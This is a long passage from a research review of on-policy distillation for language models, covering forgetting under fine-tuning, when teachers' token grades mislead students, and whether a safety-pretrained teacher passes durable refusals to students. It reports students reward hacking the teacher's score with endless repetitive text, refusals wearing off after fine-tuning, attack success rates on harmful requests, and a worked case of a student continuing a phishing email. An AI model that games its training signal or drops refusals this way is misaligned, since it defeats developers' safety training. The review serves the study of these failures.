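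This is an easy case for transferring a behaviour because the student had the behaviour before and shares its origin with the teacher, so the two models probably still worked in much the same way. IF-eval also tests only one trained behaviour, and a model can follow formatting instructions perfectly without being cautious or honest.

### Why chat data and low-rank updates fell short

Mixing in at least 30% chat data preserved most of the model's instruction following, but no mix preserved all of it. In every mix, the score on IF-eval, a test of instruction following, fell as training went on. It levelled off and partly recovered as the learning rate (the size of each update) shrank towards zero. Training on documents also affects chat behaviour because both use the same parameters.

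Chat answers from Qwen3-8B itself preserved the behaviour better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. But the IF-eval score fell even when the training data was all chat, so the documents can't be the only cause.

Thinking Machines also tried LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-32 correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

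A low-rank correction still applies to every prompt, and a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the size of the parameter change predicted forgetting poorly in a small image classifier. Their results also cast doubt on another of Thinking Machines' explanations, that the effects of reinforcement learning are fragile because it changes only a small part of a network. In the *RL's Razor* runs, most parameters seemed unchanged only because the number format rounded small updates away. With a more precise format, the models performed the same and the updates were no longer sparse.

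### Training a model on its own samples

To study the decline in performance from chat data alone, Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer the Tulu 3 prompts and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The answers came from the model's own distribution, so there was nothing to learn from them, yet its IF-eval score fell. They report that this happens at any practical learning rate, and illustrate it with the rate from the company-assistant experiment.

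They suggest this may happen because the updates cancel out on average over all the answers the model might give, but not within a finite batch. Suppose a model opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Sorry". In about a third of batches of ten replies, one opening appears at least seven times, and SFT then makes that opening more likely. The updated model differs from the one that wrote the data, so the remaining data is off-policy, and errors build up as they do in other off-policy training.

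The first part of this explanation follows from the mathematics. On-policy distillation behaves differently because a student identical to its teacher scores zero on every token, so no batch changes it.

The second part is less certain. The saved answers still come from the original model, so once the student has drifted, training on them should on average pull it back toward that model. The damage may therefore come from learning from single sampled tokens rather than from the text being off-policy. Training on the same saved answers with the original model's full distribution as the target would test this, since that update is also exactly zero at every prefix at the start. Thinking Machines did not report such a test.

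Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the second part in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained small models on answers the models had written to general-knowledge questions before training, keeping only the correct ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tests, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, they matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. But keeping only correct answers gives the model something to learn, so this is not the same experiment.

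*TMS* (2026) likewise attributes forgetting to training on fixed text, which matches the model less well as the model changes. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) counts any change in a model's predictions as forgetting if it results from training on the model's own output. Some degradation is inevitable under this definition, but that doesn't explain why it was large enough to lower the IF-eval score.

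### Does on-policy training forget less?

The best-known evidence compares SFT with reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained models on one task and measured the average loss in performance on others, including two safety tests, which covered resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests. The SFT data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

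| Student and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
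| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing reinforcement learning's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model usually made little difference to forgetting. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm also forgot little. Chen, Razin and colleagues therefore attribute the limited forgetting to the use of on-policy text.

Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. They argue that when a task has many good solutions, on-policy training tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose any even number is a correct answer, and a model gives "2" a probability of 0.6, "4" a probability of 0.2 and "7" a probability of 0.2. Reinforcement learning can remove "7" and keep the other two in proportion,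 at 0.75 and 0.25. The reverse KL from the original model is then 0.22 nats. If every SFT example has "4" as its answer, the model learns to give only that answer, and the reverse KL is 1.61 nats.

The forward KL between the original and retrained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small image classifier and 71% in language models. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their models, with a correlation of 0.52.

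If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, training on fixed text should also cause little forgetting, as long as the text requires little change to the model. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in the image classifier, where SFT on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

### Gentler fine-tuning and the choice of teacher

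Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that earlier studies exaggerated how much SFT makes models forget because they used overly aggressive settings. In one tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 more points on older abilities. When they repeated the general-knowledge test in which Llama 3.1 8B had forgotten the most, using gentler settings, SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no loss elsewhere.

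They then compared SFT with an on-policy method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with a worked answer in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) had reported that a model taught new facts reached 89% accuracy with SDFT and 80% with SFT. Joshi and colleagues chose each method's settings by the sum of its gain on the new task and its change on older ones.

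| New task for Qwen2.5-7B | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | SDFT gain | SDFT loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The on-policy method was clearly better only on the bar exam, though it also worked across a wider range of learning rates. With either method, choosing settings only by performance on the new task could cause much more forgetting. Most of the forgetting was on tests where the model had to write an answer, including tests of instruction following and refusal, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests stayed fairly stable. A lower learning rate might therefore have preserved more of the company assistant's instruction following.

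On-policy distillation can cause forgetting. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by SFT and by reinforcement learning, then used each trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The SFT teacher had lost 2.8 points on other tests, and its student lost 4.1, even though the student wrote its own training text. The reinforcement learning teacher and its student each gained 0.8 points.

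A student doesn't always lose the abilities its teacher has lost. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), aggressive supervised fine-tuning lowered a teacher's score on a general-knowledge test from 43.6% to 36.4%, but a student distilled from it on-policy scored 43.0%. A teacher that has forgotten nothing can still make its student worse at some tasks. When Hugging Face distilled mathematics into a 4-billion-parameter student, the student's score on hard science questions fell by about 10% with a 235-billion-parameter teacher but stayed stable with a 30-billion-parameter one. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) warns that scoring every token can reinforce a teacher's formatting habits and errors as strongly as its useful behaviour.

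Some direct comparisons of on-policy and off-policy distillation still favour the on-policy method. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student learning from a teacher that was given safety instructions kept about four points more medical accuracy when it trained on its own text than when it trained off-policy. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also found more forgetting after SFT on the teacher's successful answers than after on-policy distillation.

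### Restoring behaviour by imitation

Thinking Machines did not report what would have happened if the 70/30 model had instead trained on more answers from the original model. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with two Qwen3 models, a 4-billion-parameter one fine-tuned for role-play and an 8-billion-parameter one trained for medicine.

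In each case, the original model taught general behaviour on 10,000 public prompts, and the specialised model taught its own speciality on another 10,000.

| Model | IF-eval, role-play | IF-eval, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Specialised | 67.7% | 49.0% |
| After SFT on teachers' answers | 76.0% | 48.6% |
| After on-policy distillation | 79.7% | 48.1% |
| After modified on-policy distillation | 80.4% | 59.9% |

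For the role-play model, imitation (SFT) restored about half of the lost instruction following, and standard on-policy distillation restored about three quarters. This is the most direct evidence that the student's own text helps restore a behaviour. However, the on-policy methods had matched training budgets, and the paper does not say whether SFT had the same budget. The difference was also smaller across nine general tests, where SFT averaged 42.1, on-policy distillation 43.8, and the original model 53.4.

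For the medical model, neither standard method restored any instruction following. Chen, Ou and colleagues found that the two teachers, the original model and the specialist, often pushed the student in opposing directions. Their modified method alternates between the teachers, with three updates from the original model for each one from the specialist, and concentrates on the answers where student and teacher differ most. It recovered less than a third of the instruction following the model had lost.

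How well the model follows instructions before distillation may matter too. The medical model followed them about as poorly as the company assistant trained on documents alone, which scored 45%. Thinking Machines reported distillation only for the 70/30 model, which still scored 79%, so distillation may have worked only because the chat data had preserved most of the behaviour.

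## When the teacher's grades stop being useful

On-policy distillation assumes that a teacher gives good guidance on text it would never have written. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL an "unhackable" reward, whereas a student can learn to exploit most reward models. But a low reverse KL shows that the student tends to behave well "from the teacher model's point of view", and this agreement helps only if the teacher's probabilities are sensible on the student's text.

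The teacher correctly solves the puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan by itself. But when it graded the student's response, it penalised only the words where the student's reasoning began to go wrong, and not the wrong answer that followed from them.

In this case the grading was still useful, since a student that avoids the wrong turns also avoids the wrong answer. But the teacher has to penalize the wrong turn itself, because Thinking Machines credits each token only with its own score. If it doesn't, penalties on later tokens can't make that turn less likely.

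### Why a stronger teacher can fail

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) investigates why a student sometimes learns nothing from a strong teacher. It proposes two conditions for success. The teacher and student should have compatible "thinking patterns", meaning that they assign high probability to similar next tokens at the same point in a text. The teacher should also have capabilities that the student's training didn't cover.

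To test the first condition, they distilled two 4-billion-parameter teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with no assistant training. One teacher was the finished Qwen3-4B assistant, and the other was the 4-billion-parameter base model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two had broadly similar scores, but the second was consistently the better teacher. It also started with a higher overlap ratio, the share of the student's 16 most likely tokens that are also among the teacher's 16 most likely.

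The evidence for the second condition comes from the R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on worked reasoning. JustRL-1.5B is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's scores compared with the student's | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Higher | Closed over 80% of the gap |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Higher | No improvement |
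| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Lower | Fell to its level before reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | Slightly higher | Fell to about the same level |

The last two rows show the "reverse distillation" experiment. Training under a teacher that scored slightly higher than the student made the student worse, in almost the same way as training under its own earlier version. Li and colleagues conclude that the student takes on the teacher's way of reasoning, regardless of the teacher's scores.

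This suggests that distillation could undo a student's trained dispositions. For example, if reinforcement learning has made a student more cautious, distilling from a larger model that never had this training could remove the caution, even if the larger model does better on every exam. The same effect helped with the company assistant, because its developers wanted to restore its earlier behaviour.

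The second condition is not a strict rule, however. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, R1-Distill-32B taught R1-Distill-7B, a model from the same family with the same kind of training, and the student's average over six mathematics and programming tests rose from 38.8% to 45.8%. If the 32-billion-parameter model's larger lead counts as a new capability, it is hard to tell in advance which teachers meet the condition.

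It is also unclear how new the capability has to be. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied the successful pair, JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B. They sampled 256 answers to each of 90 competition problems before and after distillation. For each problem that only the trained student had solved, they drew 768 more answers from the original student and checked the reasoning by hand. They found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The check favoured this result, because only the original student got extra attempts. Still, distillation seems mainly to have made correct answers more frequent.

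### Training on the tokens both models consider

In the successful run, the overlap ratio rose from about 72% to 91%, while in the failed run it barely changed. The shared tokens held 97 to 99% of each model's probability throughout. When Li and colleagues trained the student only on the shared tokens, it did nearly as well as when they used all 16 of its most likely tokens. It did much worse when they trained it only on tokens that were in one model's top 16 but not the other's.

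The second result is stronger evidence than the rising ratio. Going from 72% to 91% adds only about three shared tokens out of 16, and those three must be improbable if the tokens already shared held almost all the probability. The rise may therefore be more a result of successful training than a cause of it.

Li and colleagues suggest two remedies for an incompatible teacher:

- **Start with teacher text.** They fine-tuned the student on 200,000 responses from Qwen3-4B before on-policy distillation. It scored higher throughout than a student that skipped this step, though it had also received far more training.
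- **Use the teacher's own prompts.** Rewording the instructions to match those from the teacher's training improved scores on all three mathematics tests. Using the same problems as the teacher's training also helped, but lowered the student's entropy, so they advise mixing in other prompts.

A teacher can fail even if it usually scores correct answers higher than wrong ones. Li and colleagues averaged the token scores in each of the student's answers. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the successful teacher scored the correct one higher 73% of the time, and the failed teacher 75%. Li and colleagues suspect that the failed teacher's corrections at different tokens partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

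### The signal weakens along the text

Li and colleagues measured how a teacher's guidance changes with length by cutting off student texts at different points and letting the teacher finish them. The student texts were all longer than 16,000 tokens. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was 2 points. These attempts were all unusually long, so many had probably already gone wrong.

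*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* calls this effect "supervision fidelity decay". When R1-Distill-32B finished texts started by R1-Distill-1.5B, the teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part got longer. A curve fitted to the results dropped from a ceiling of 75% to a floor of 41%, with its midpoint at about 7,400 tokens. After distillation, the floor was 23% and the midpoint about 7,000 tokens. Training seems to have made the student's long texts harder for the teacher to continue to a correct answer, but the trained student may instead have finished easy problems sooner, leaving harder ones among the long texts.

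The teacher stayed much more confident on long texts of its own, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also separated the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, and found that the teacher's accuracy dropped markedly with length on the incorrect ones. It therefore grades the whole text when the student succeeds and only an early part when it fails. *O$^2$PD* (2026) likewise concentrates training on early tokens. In its tests, a teacher got 85.8% of problems right by itself, but its accuracy fell as a weaker student wrote more of the solution beforehand.

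A teacher that is unsure what comes next gives scores that carry little information. Suppose it spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens. A token the student gave a probability of 0.6 then scores ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79, and one the student gave 0.05 scores +0.69, regardless of which token is better. These scores make the student's text more random, whereas *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that such a signal reinforces the student's existing preferences. The added randomness fits what Li and colleagues saw when they allowed texts of up to 15,000 tokens. The student's entropy rose first at the end of its texts, and the rise then spread back towards the beginning.

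*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* addresses this problem by looking one token ahead. Where the student is uncertain, the algorithm takes the student's eight most likely tokens and checks how confident the teacher would be about the token after each one. It then rewards the tokens that leave the teacher more confident. The table gives a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on three years of AIME problems.

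| Longest text allowed in training | Standard on-policy distillation | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4% | 33.9% |
| 9,000 tokens | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| 16,000 tokens | 37.4% | 38.6% |
| 39,000 tokens | 35.1% | 39.3% |

The standard method lost about two points between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, much less than the teacher's accuracy fell. Most of what a student needs to learn may come early in a text. For a 7-billion-parameter student, lookahead raised the average score on the six tests by 2.6 points.

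The student could also exploit the new reward. When the researchers gave it ten times as much weight, the student learned to write repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problems. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 46.7% to 37.1%.

### High scores for text the teacher never writes

Standard on-policy distillation can fail in the same way without any added reward. Cui and colleagues compared the successful JustRL run with one in which Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

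| Model | Correct | Average length in tokens | Reached length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

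The second student learned to write endlessly, although its teacher almost never does. The training loss fell smoothly in both runs, so a developer watching only that curve would have seen nothing wrong. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also distilled Qwen3-4B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and found that the total score kept rising while accuracy fell.

Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They found the cause in the teacher's scores before training began, by ranking the untrained student's answers by average token score. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the top-ranked answers were more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, nearly all the top-ranked answers were wrong, and more of them were overlong and repetitive.

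Repetition can score well for the same reason that the wrong answer about the ice cubes did. Once a text has repeated a sentence several times, both models assign a high probability to repeating it again, so each repeated token scores close to zero. Most other tokens score below zero. If 100 ordinary tokens average −0.3 and 900 repeated ones score zero, the average for the whole text is −0.03. Training then makes the ordinary tokens less likely but does little to discourage the repetition.

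Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, found a more mundane cause for the same pair of models. A language model stops by writing a special end token, and Qwen3's base and assistant models tend to use different ones. At the end of an answer, the student initially gave its own end token a probability of about 0.8. The teacher would also have stopped there, but with the other token, so it gave the student's token a low grade. Training then pushed the probability of the student's end token almost to zero. The student didn't learn the teacher's end token either, because it gave that token a probability of about one in 100 billion and so never wrote it.

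Telling the software to accept both end tokens made little difference. Counting them as one action when computing the score largely fixed the problem in Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models. K2-Horizon still began giving overlong answers late in training, so the mismatch isn't the only cause.

This finding also weakens the case for compatible thinking patterns. The less effective teacher in that experiment was the same Qwen3-4B assistant, while the better one came from a base model and probably still used the student's end token. The end token may therefore explain some of the difference between them.

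A similar mismatch could damage a disposition. Suppose a student opens with "Sorry" 80% of the time, "Sure" 19% and "I" (as in "I can't help") 1%, while its teacher opens with "I" 98% of the time and "Sorry" and "Sure" 1% each. Both models usually refuse. But at first, the average update under reverse KL lowers the student's raw score for "Sorry" and raises its score for "Sure" more than twice as much as its score for "I". The student would comply more often until "I" became common enough to displace "Sure". This is only a calculation, and real models seldom differ so sharply in how they word a refusal.

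Cui and colleagues tested two fixes. Ignoring every answer that reached the length limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%, although training then used only about a tenth of the answers. Starting from a student already fine-tuned on the teacher's text raised accuracy to 16.4% and prevented the collapse. That student wrote few endless answers for training to reinforce, and it had probably also learned the teacher's end token.

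### Repairing the text before grading it

The idea behind DAgger was that a student should practise on its own mistakes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested an extreme version by training Qwen3-1.7B only on 904 problems that it got right at most three quarters of the time. They tried eight configurations, varying the KL direction, the teacher's size and which parts of the student could change. Accuracy fell in all eight, even though the student kept moving closer to its teacher. Eight falls out of eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

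The size of the effect is uncertain. Three repeats of one configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points on a test with only 30 problems. The same software improved a weaker student on school arithmetic from 43.6% to 48.2%, but both the student and the difficulty of the problems were different. The choice of student may matter most. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, distilling Qwen3-32B into a finished Qwen3-1.7B model also raised accuracy at first and then steadily lowered it.

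In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain how training on errors could fail even with a perfect teacher. They define "prefix failure" as a point from which almost no continuation reaches the right answer without going back. There, the teacher splits its probability between carrying on and a word such as "Wait" that begins a correction. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, and the student gives most of its probability to carrying on, so "Wait" has little influence on training.

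The teacher also grades the student's text only after it is complete. If the teacher favours "Wait" at one position, the next position still follows the student's original word, where the teacher can only favour "Wait" again, so the student never receives guidance on what should come after "Wait".

In their method, the teacher reads the student's whole attempt and writes a corrected version. The student then trains on the teacher's probabilities along the corrected text, using forward KL. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was as follows:

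| Student | Before training | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation | With corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.4% | 26.1% | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 33.3% | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.9% |

Correcting the text added about two points to standard distillation but less than one to reinforcement learning. It takes extra computation because the teacher has to write a full solution, though the corrected texts tend to be shorter.

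The method is less on-policy because the teacher writes the final text, so the student no longer trains on the prefixes it got wrong. This may be worthwhile for mathematics, but it could remove the intended benefit of on-policy training when the goal is to teach a disposition. For example, a teacher asked to correct a half-written scam would probably replace the whole text with a refusal, and the student would get no practice in stopping midway.

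Other proposals keep the student's prefixes. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, discard a text if the teacher's total score is high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher to finish student-written texts correctly before distillation starts. Both rely on answers that a program can check. A developer teaching a student to be cautious would need some other judge of the outcome, and the student could learn that judge's mistakes.

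### A student already committed to a harmful course

None of these experiments tested refusal, so applying their results to harmful replies is inference. Suppose a student agrees to write a phishing email and has finished two paragraphs. Its teacher would have refused at the first word. But with two paragraphs already written, the teacher may rate a third as the most likely continuation, just as it rated the wrong answer about the ice cubes as likely. It would then give the third paragraph little or no penalty.

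The opening words would still receive a large correction, and a student that learns to refuse at the start has no email to continue. The danger is in cases where correcting the opening doesn't help, such as when a user types the first lines of the reply or an agent reaches a harmful action through steps that each looked acceptable.

Even a weak signal could be enough if it recurs. If the student learns to match a teacher that would stop with 30% probability after each sentence, fewer than 3% of harmful drafts would get past ten sentences, compared with about 90% if that probability were only 1%. The results on mathematics suggest that the teacher's resistance might weaken as the text gets longer, and *EOPSA* reports such a late collapse in safety training.

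The prediction drawn from DAgger is that on-policy training should help most on prefixes the student reaches much more often than its teacher, but the teacher's probabilities are also least reliable on those prefixes. A developer could check the teacher's reliability on them before training by giving it the student's harmful replies, cut off at different lengths, and counting how often it stops.

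## A safety-pretrained teacher and larger students from other model families

Developers usually teach a model to refuse after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from raw text. Refusals learned this late can wear off when someone fine-tunes the model, even on harmless mathematics problems. In safety pretraining, developers include safety-related text in the first stage, and the resulting refusals survive fine-tuning better. Shang and colleagues call safety learned this way "native safety". Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so they tested whether one small model with native safety could pass it on to ordinary models by grading their text. Most other on-policy safety training uses self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with a safety prompt, so the student is limited to what the prompted model can already do.

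### The teacher and the loss

The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its developers started from the web text used to train SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size, and scored each document for risk. They rewrote moderately unsafe documents as safer text with more context, and turned highly unsafe ones into educational articles and dialogues containing refusals.

The distillation prompts came from these three collections of rewritten text. For each prompt, the student wrote two replies of up to 256 tokens. At every position, the algorithm took the student's 16 most likely tokens, rescaled both models' probabilities to sum to one over those tokens, and computed the reverse KL between them. The short replies limited how much the teacher's guidance could weaken over the course of a reply.

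The rescaling can hide the teacher's preference for a token outside the student's top 16. Suppose the student splits its probability evenly between "Sure" and "Here", and "Sorry" is not among its top 16. If the teacher gives "Sorry" 0.99 and the other two 0.005 each, both models' rescaled probabilities for "Sure" and "Here" are 0.5 each. The loss is zero, even though the teacher would almost always refuse.

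A second part of the loss makes this less likely:

loss = 0.7 · (reverse KL on the student's replies) + 0.3 · (SFT loss on instruction data)

The instruction data were meant to preserve the student's general abilities, but two of the three datasets also contain safety examples. The student therefore learned refusals partly from fixed text, which should keep refusal tokens among those it is likely to produce. The baseline, ordinary safety training, used the same instruction data without distillation.

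### Refusal before and after mathematics training

Shang and colleagues measured the attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning each model on school mathematics problems. Utility is the average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. All the students in this table started as SmolLM2-1.7B.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Increase (points) | Utility |
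|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model, after ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |
| Ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| On-policy, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |
| Off-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
| On-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |

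Every student refused almost everything before fine-tuning, so a test at that point would have shown little difference. After fine-tuning, the student trained on-policy under the safety-pretrained teacher complied about a third as often as the others.

This student did not pick up its teacher's weaknesses. Even after instruction training, the safety-pretrained teacher scored 26.56% on a test with four options per question and 21.13% on one with five, barely better than guessing. A developer can therefore use a teacher to instill one disposition even if the teacher is poor at nearly everything else, at least when the prompts concern that disposition and other data maintain the student's abilities.

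The third row is a control in which the teacher had become safe only after pretraining. On-policy distillation from this teacher did not protect the student, which ended up at 15.82%, close to the 14.16% of a model trained like the teacher. Grading the student's own text was not enough by itself, and the teacher also needed the durable kind of safety. The two teachers also differed in that the safety-pretrained one had no instruction training when it did the grading.

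It is surprising that durability transfers, because the loss compares only next-token probabilities. Two models could have the same probabilities on every training prompt and still change differently under later fine-tuning.

The durability that transferred was limited. In a harsher test, Shang and colleagues replaced some of the mathematics problems with harmful questions and answers, and measured compliance on 500 other harmful questions. With no harmful examples, the distilled student complied with 21.4% of requests and the ordinary one with 38.4%. With 10% harmful examples, the figures were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards the two students were about equal. At 20%, the safety-pretrained model complied with only 23.2% of requests.

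### The same teacher, on-policy and off-policy

The fourth and fifth rows of the table are the closest test of whether on-policy training transfers a disposition better than off-policy training. Both students had the same teacher and prompts, but the off-policy student trained on replies the teacher wrote. Its attack success rate rose by 15.16 points, compared with 5.00 for the on-policy student and 11.58 for the baseline.

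Off-policy distillation therefore left the student slightly less robust than no distillation, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The average gives the four test sets equal weight, although the percentages imply that they contain 320, 50, 100 and 520 requests. Of the 990 requests in total, the off-policy student complied with 108 after fine-tuning and the baseline with 99. The off-policy student did better than the baseline on two of the four sets. These results suggest that off-policy distillation gave no lasting benefit. The on-policy student complied with only 35 requests, a gap too large to be explained by a few borderline answers.

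But the on-policy student trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, so the source of the text wasn't the only difference between them. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments, the choice of KL changed the student's entropy more than the source of the text did, so the difference in KL could account for much of the gap here.

For example, forward KL may have left the off-policy student with a fair amount of probability on compliance. The tests would not have shown this, because Shang and colleagues always had the model write its most probable token. The student could then look almost perfectly safe, at 0.31%, until a little fine-tuning made compliance the most probable reply. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train one student with reverse KL on the teacher's text and another with forward KL on its own text.

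Shang and colleagues attribute the gap to the source of the text. They had the original SmolLM2 continue harmful prompts and, wherever it wrote a harmful word, measured how much each kind of training had lowered that word's probability. On-policy distillation lowered it much more than off-policy distillation did, and ordinary safety training hardly changed it. A student reaches the prefixes before these words but a safe teacher rarely does, and DAgger's logic predicts the largest advantage on such prefixes. However, the five words in their chart are ones that the on-policy student and the safety-pretrained model both suppress strongly, so the chart was bound to favour the on-policy student.

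In samples taken during training, the student was asked for tools that collect email addresses. At step 250 it apologised and then described some anyway, but by step 500 it had stopped giving the information. This is only one request, but the student seems to have learned to start a refusal before it learned to follow through.

### Grading text split into different tokens

So far, the student and teacher have split text into tokens the same way. Models from different families often don't, so a teacher may have no probability for the exact token the student wrote.

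Suppose the teacher has a single token for "cannot" and gives it probability 0.2. The student writes the word as two tokens, "can" with probability 0.5 and then "not" with probability 0.4. Its probability for the whole word is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as the teacher's, so the score should be zero. Comparing only the first tokens would give ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, wrongly penalizing the student. Every later comparison would also be misaligned by one token.

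*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing chunks of text. Its algorithm moves through both versions of the text and ends a chunk as soon as the two have spelled out the same characters. It adds up each model's log probabilities within the chunk and subtracts the student's total from the teacher's. It then divides the difference among the student's tokens in proportion to the log probabilities the student gave them. If the teacher had given "cannot" 0.6, the chunk's score would be ln(0.6/0.2) = +1.10. "Can" would receive +0.47, and "not", to which the student gave a lower probability, +0.63.

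With this method, a Llama student with 8 billion parameters learned from a Qwen3 teacher and improved by an average of 5.6 points across mathematics, science and programming. A Qwen3 student improved by 5.5 points with a teacher that uses the same tokens. Niu and colleagues conclude that mismatched tokens do not weaken distillation, but the Llama student had more room to improve because it started at 35.1%, compared with 52.6% for the Qwen3 student. On one multiple-choice science test, the Llama student's score rose from 1.5% to 7.6%. Random guessing should score higher than both, so some of that gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected format.

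Chunks can still produce false penalties. Suppose the teacher gives "cannot" a probability of 0.80 and "can" 0.15, while the student starts both words with the token "can" and gives it 0.95. If the student goes on to write "can help", the token "can" forms a chunk by itself and scores ln(0.15/0.95) = −1.85. Training then discourages the token the student needs for writing "cannot". Adding the teacher's probabilities for the two words gives 0.95 and removes the false penalty. *Beyond Token Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, pooling teacher tokens with related beginnings and separately training the student to complete them. The paper reports gains in mathematics, programming and science with a trillion-parameter teacher and a 35-billion-parameter student.

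For the Llama students, Shang and colleagues used GOLD, a method from Hugging Face. GOLD also groups tokens that cover the same text and multiplies probabilities within a group, but it compares whole distributions. If a token is spelled the same in both vocabularies, GOLD uses JSD to compare the two models' probabilities for it directly. For the remaining tokens, it sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the differences between values of the same rank.

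That second comparison, called Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), ignores what the tokens mean. If the teacher gives "Sorry" 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the student gives "Sorry" 0.1 and "Sure" 0.9, both sorted lists are 0.9, 0.1 and the distance is zero. In GOLD, this weakness affects only tokens without a match. ULD alone could hardly teach a student when to refuse, and because it pairs tokens by position, the pairs become misaligned at the first word the two models split differently.

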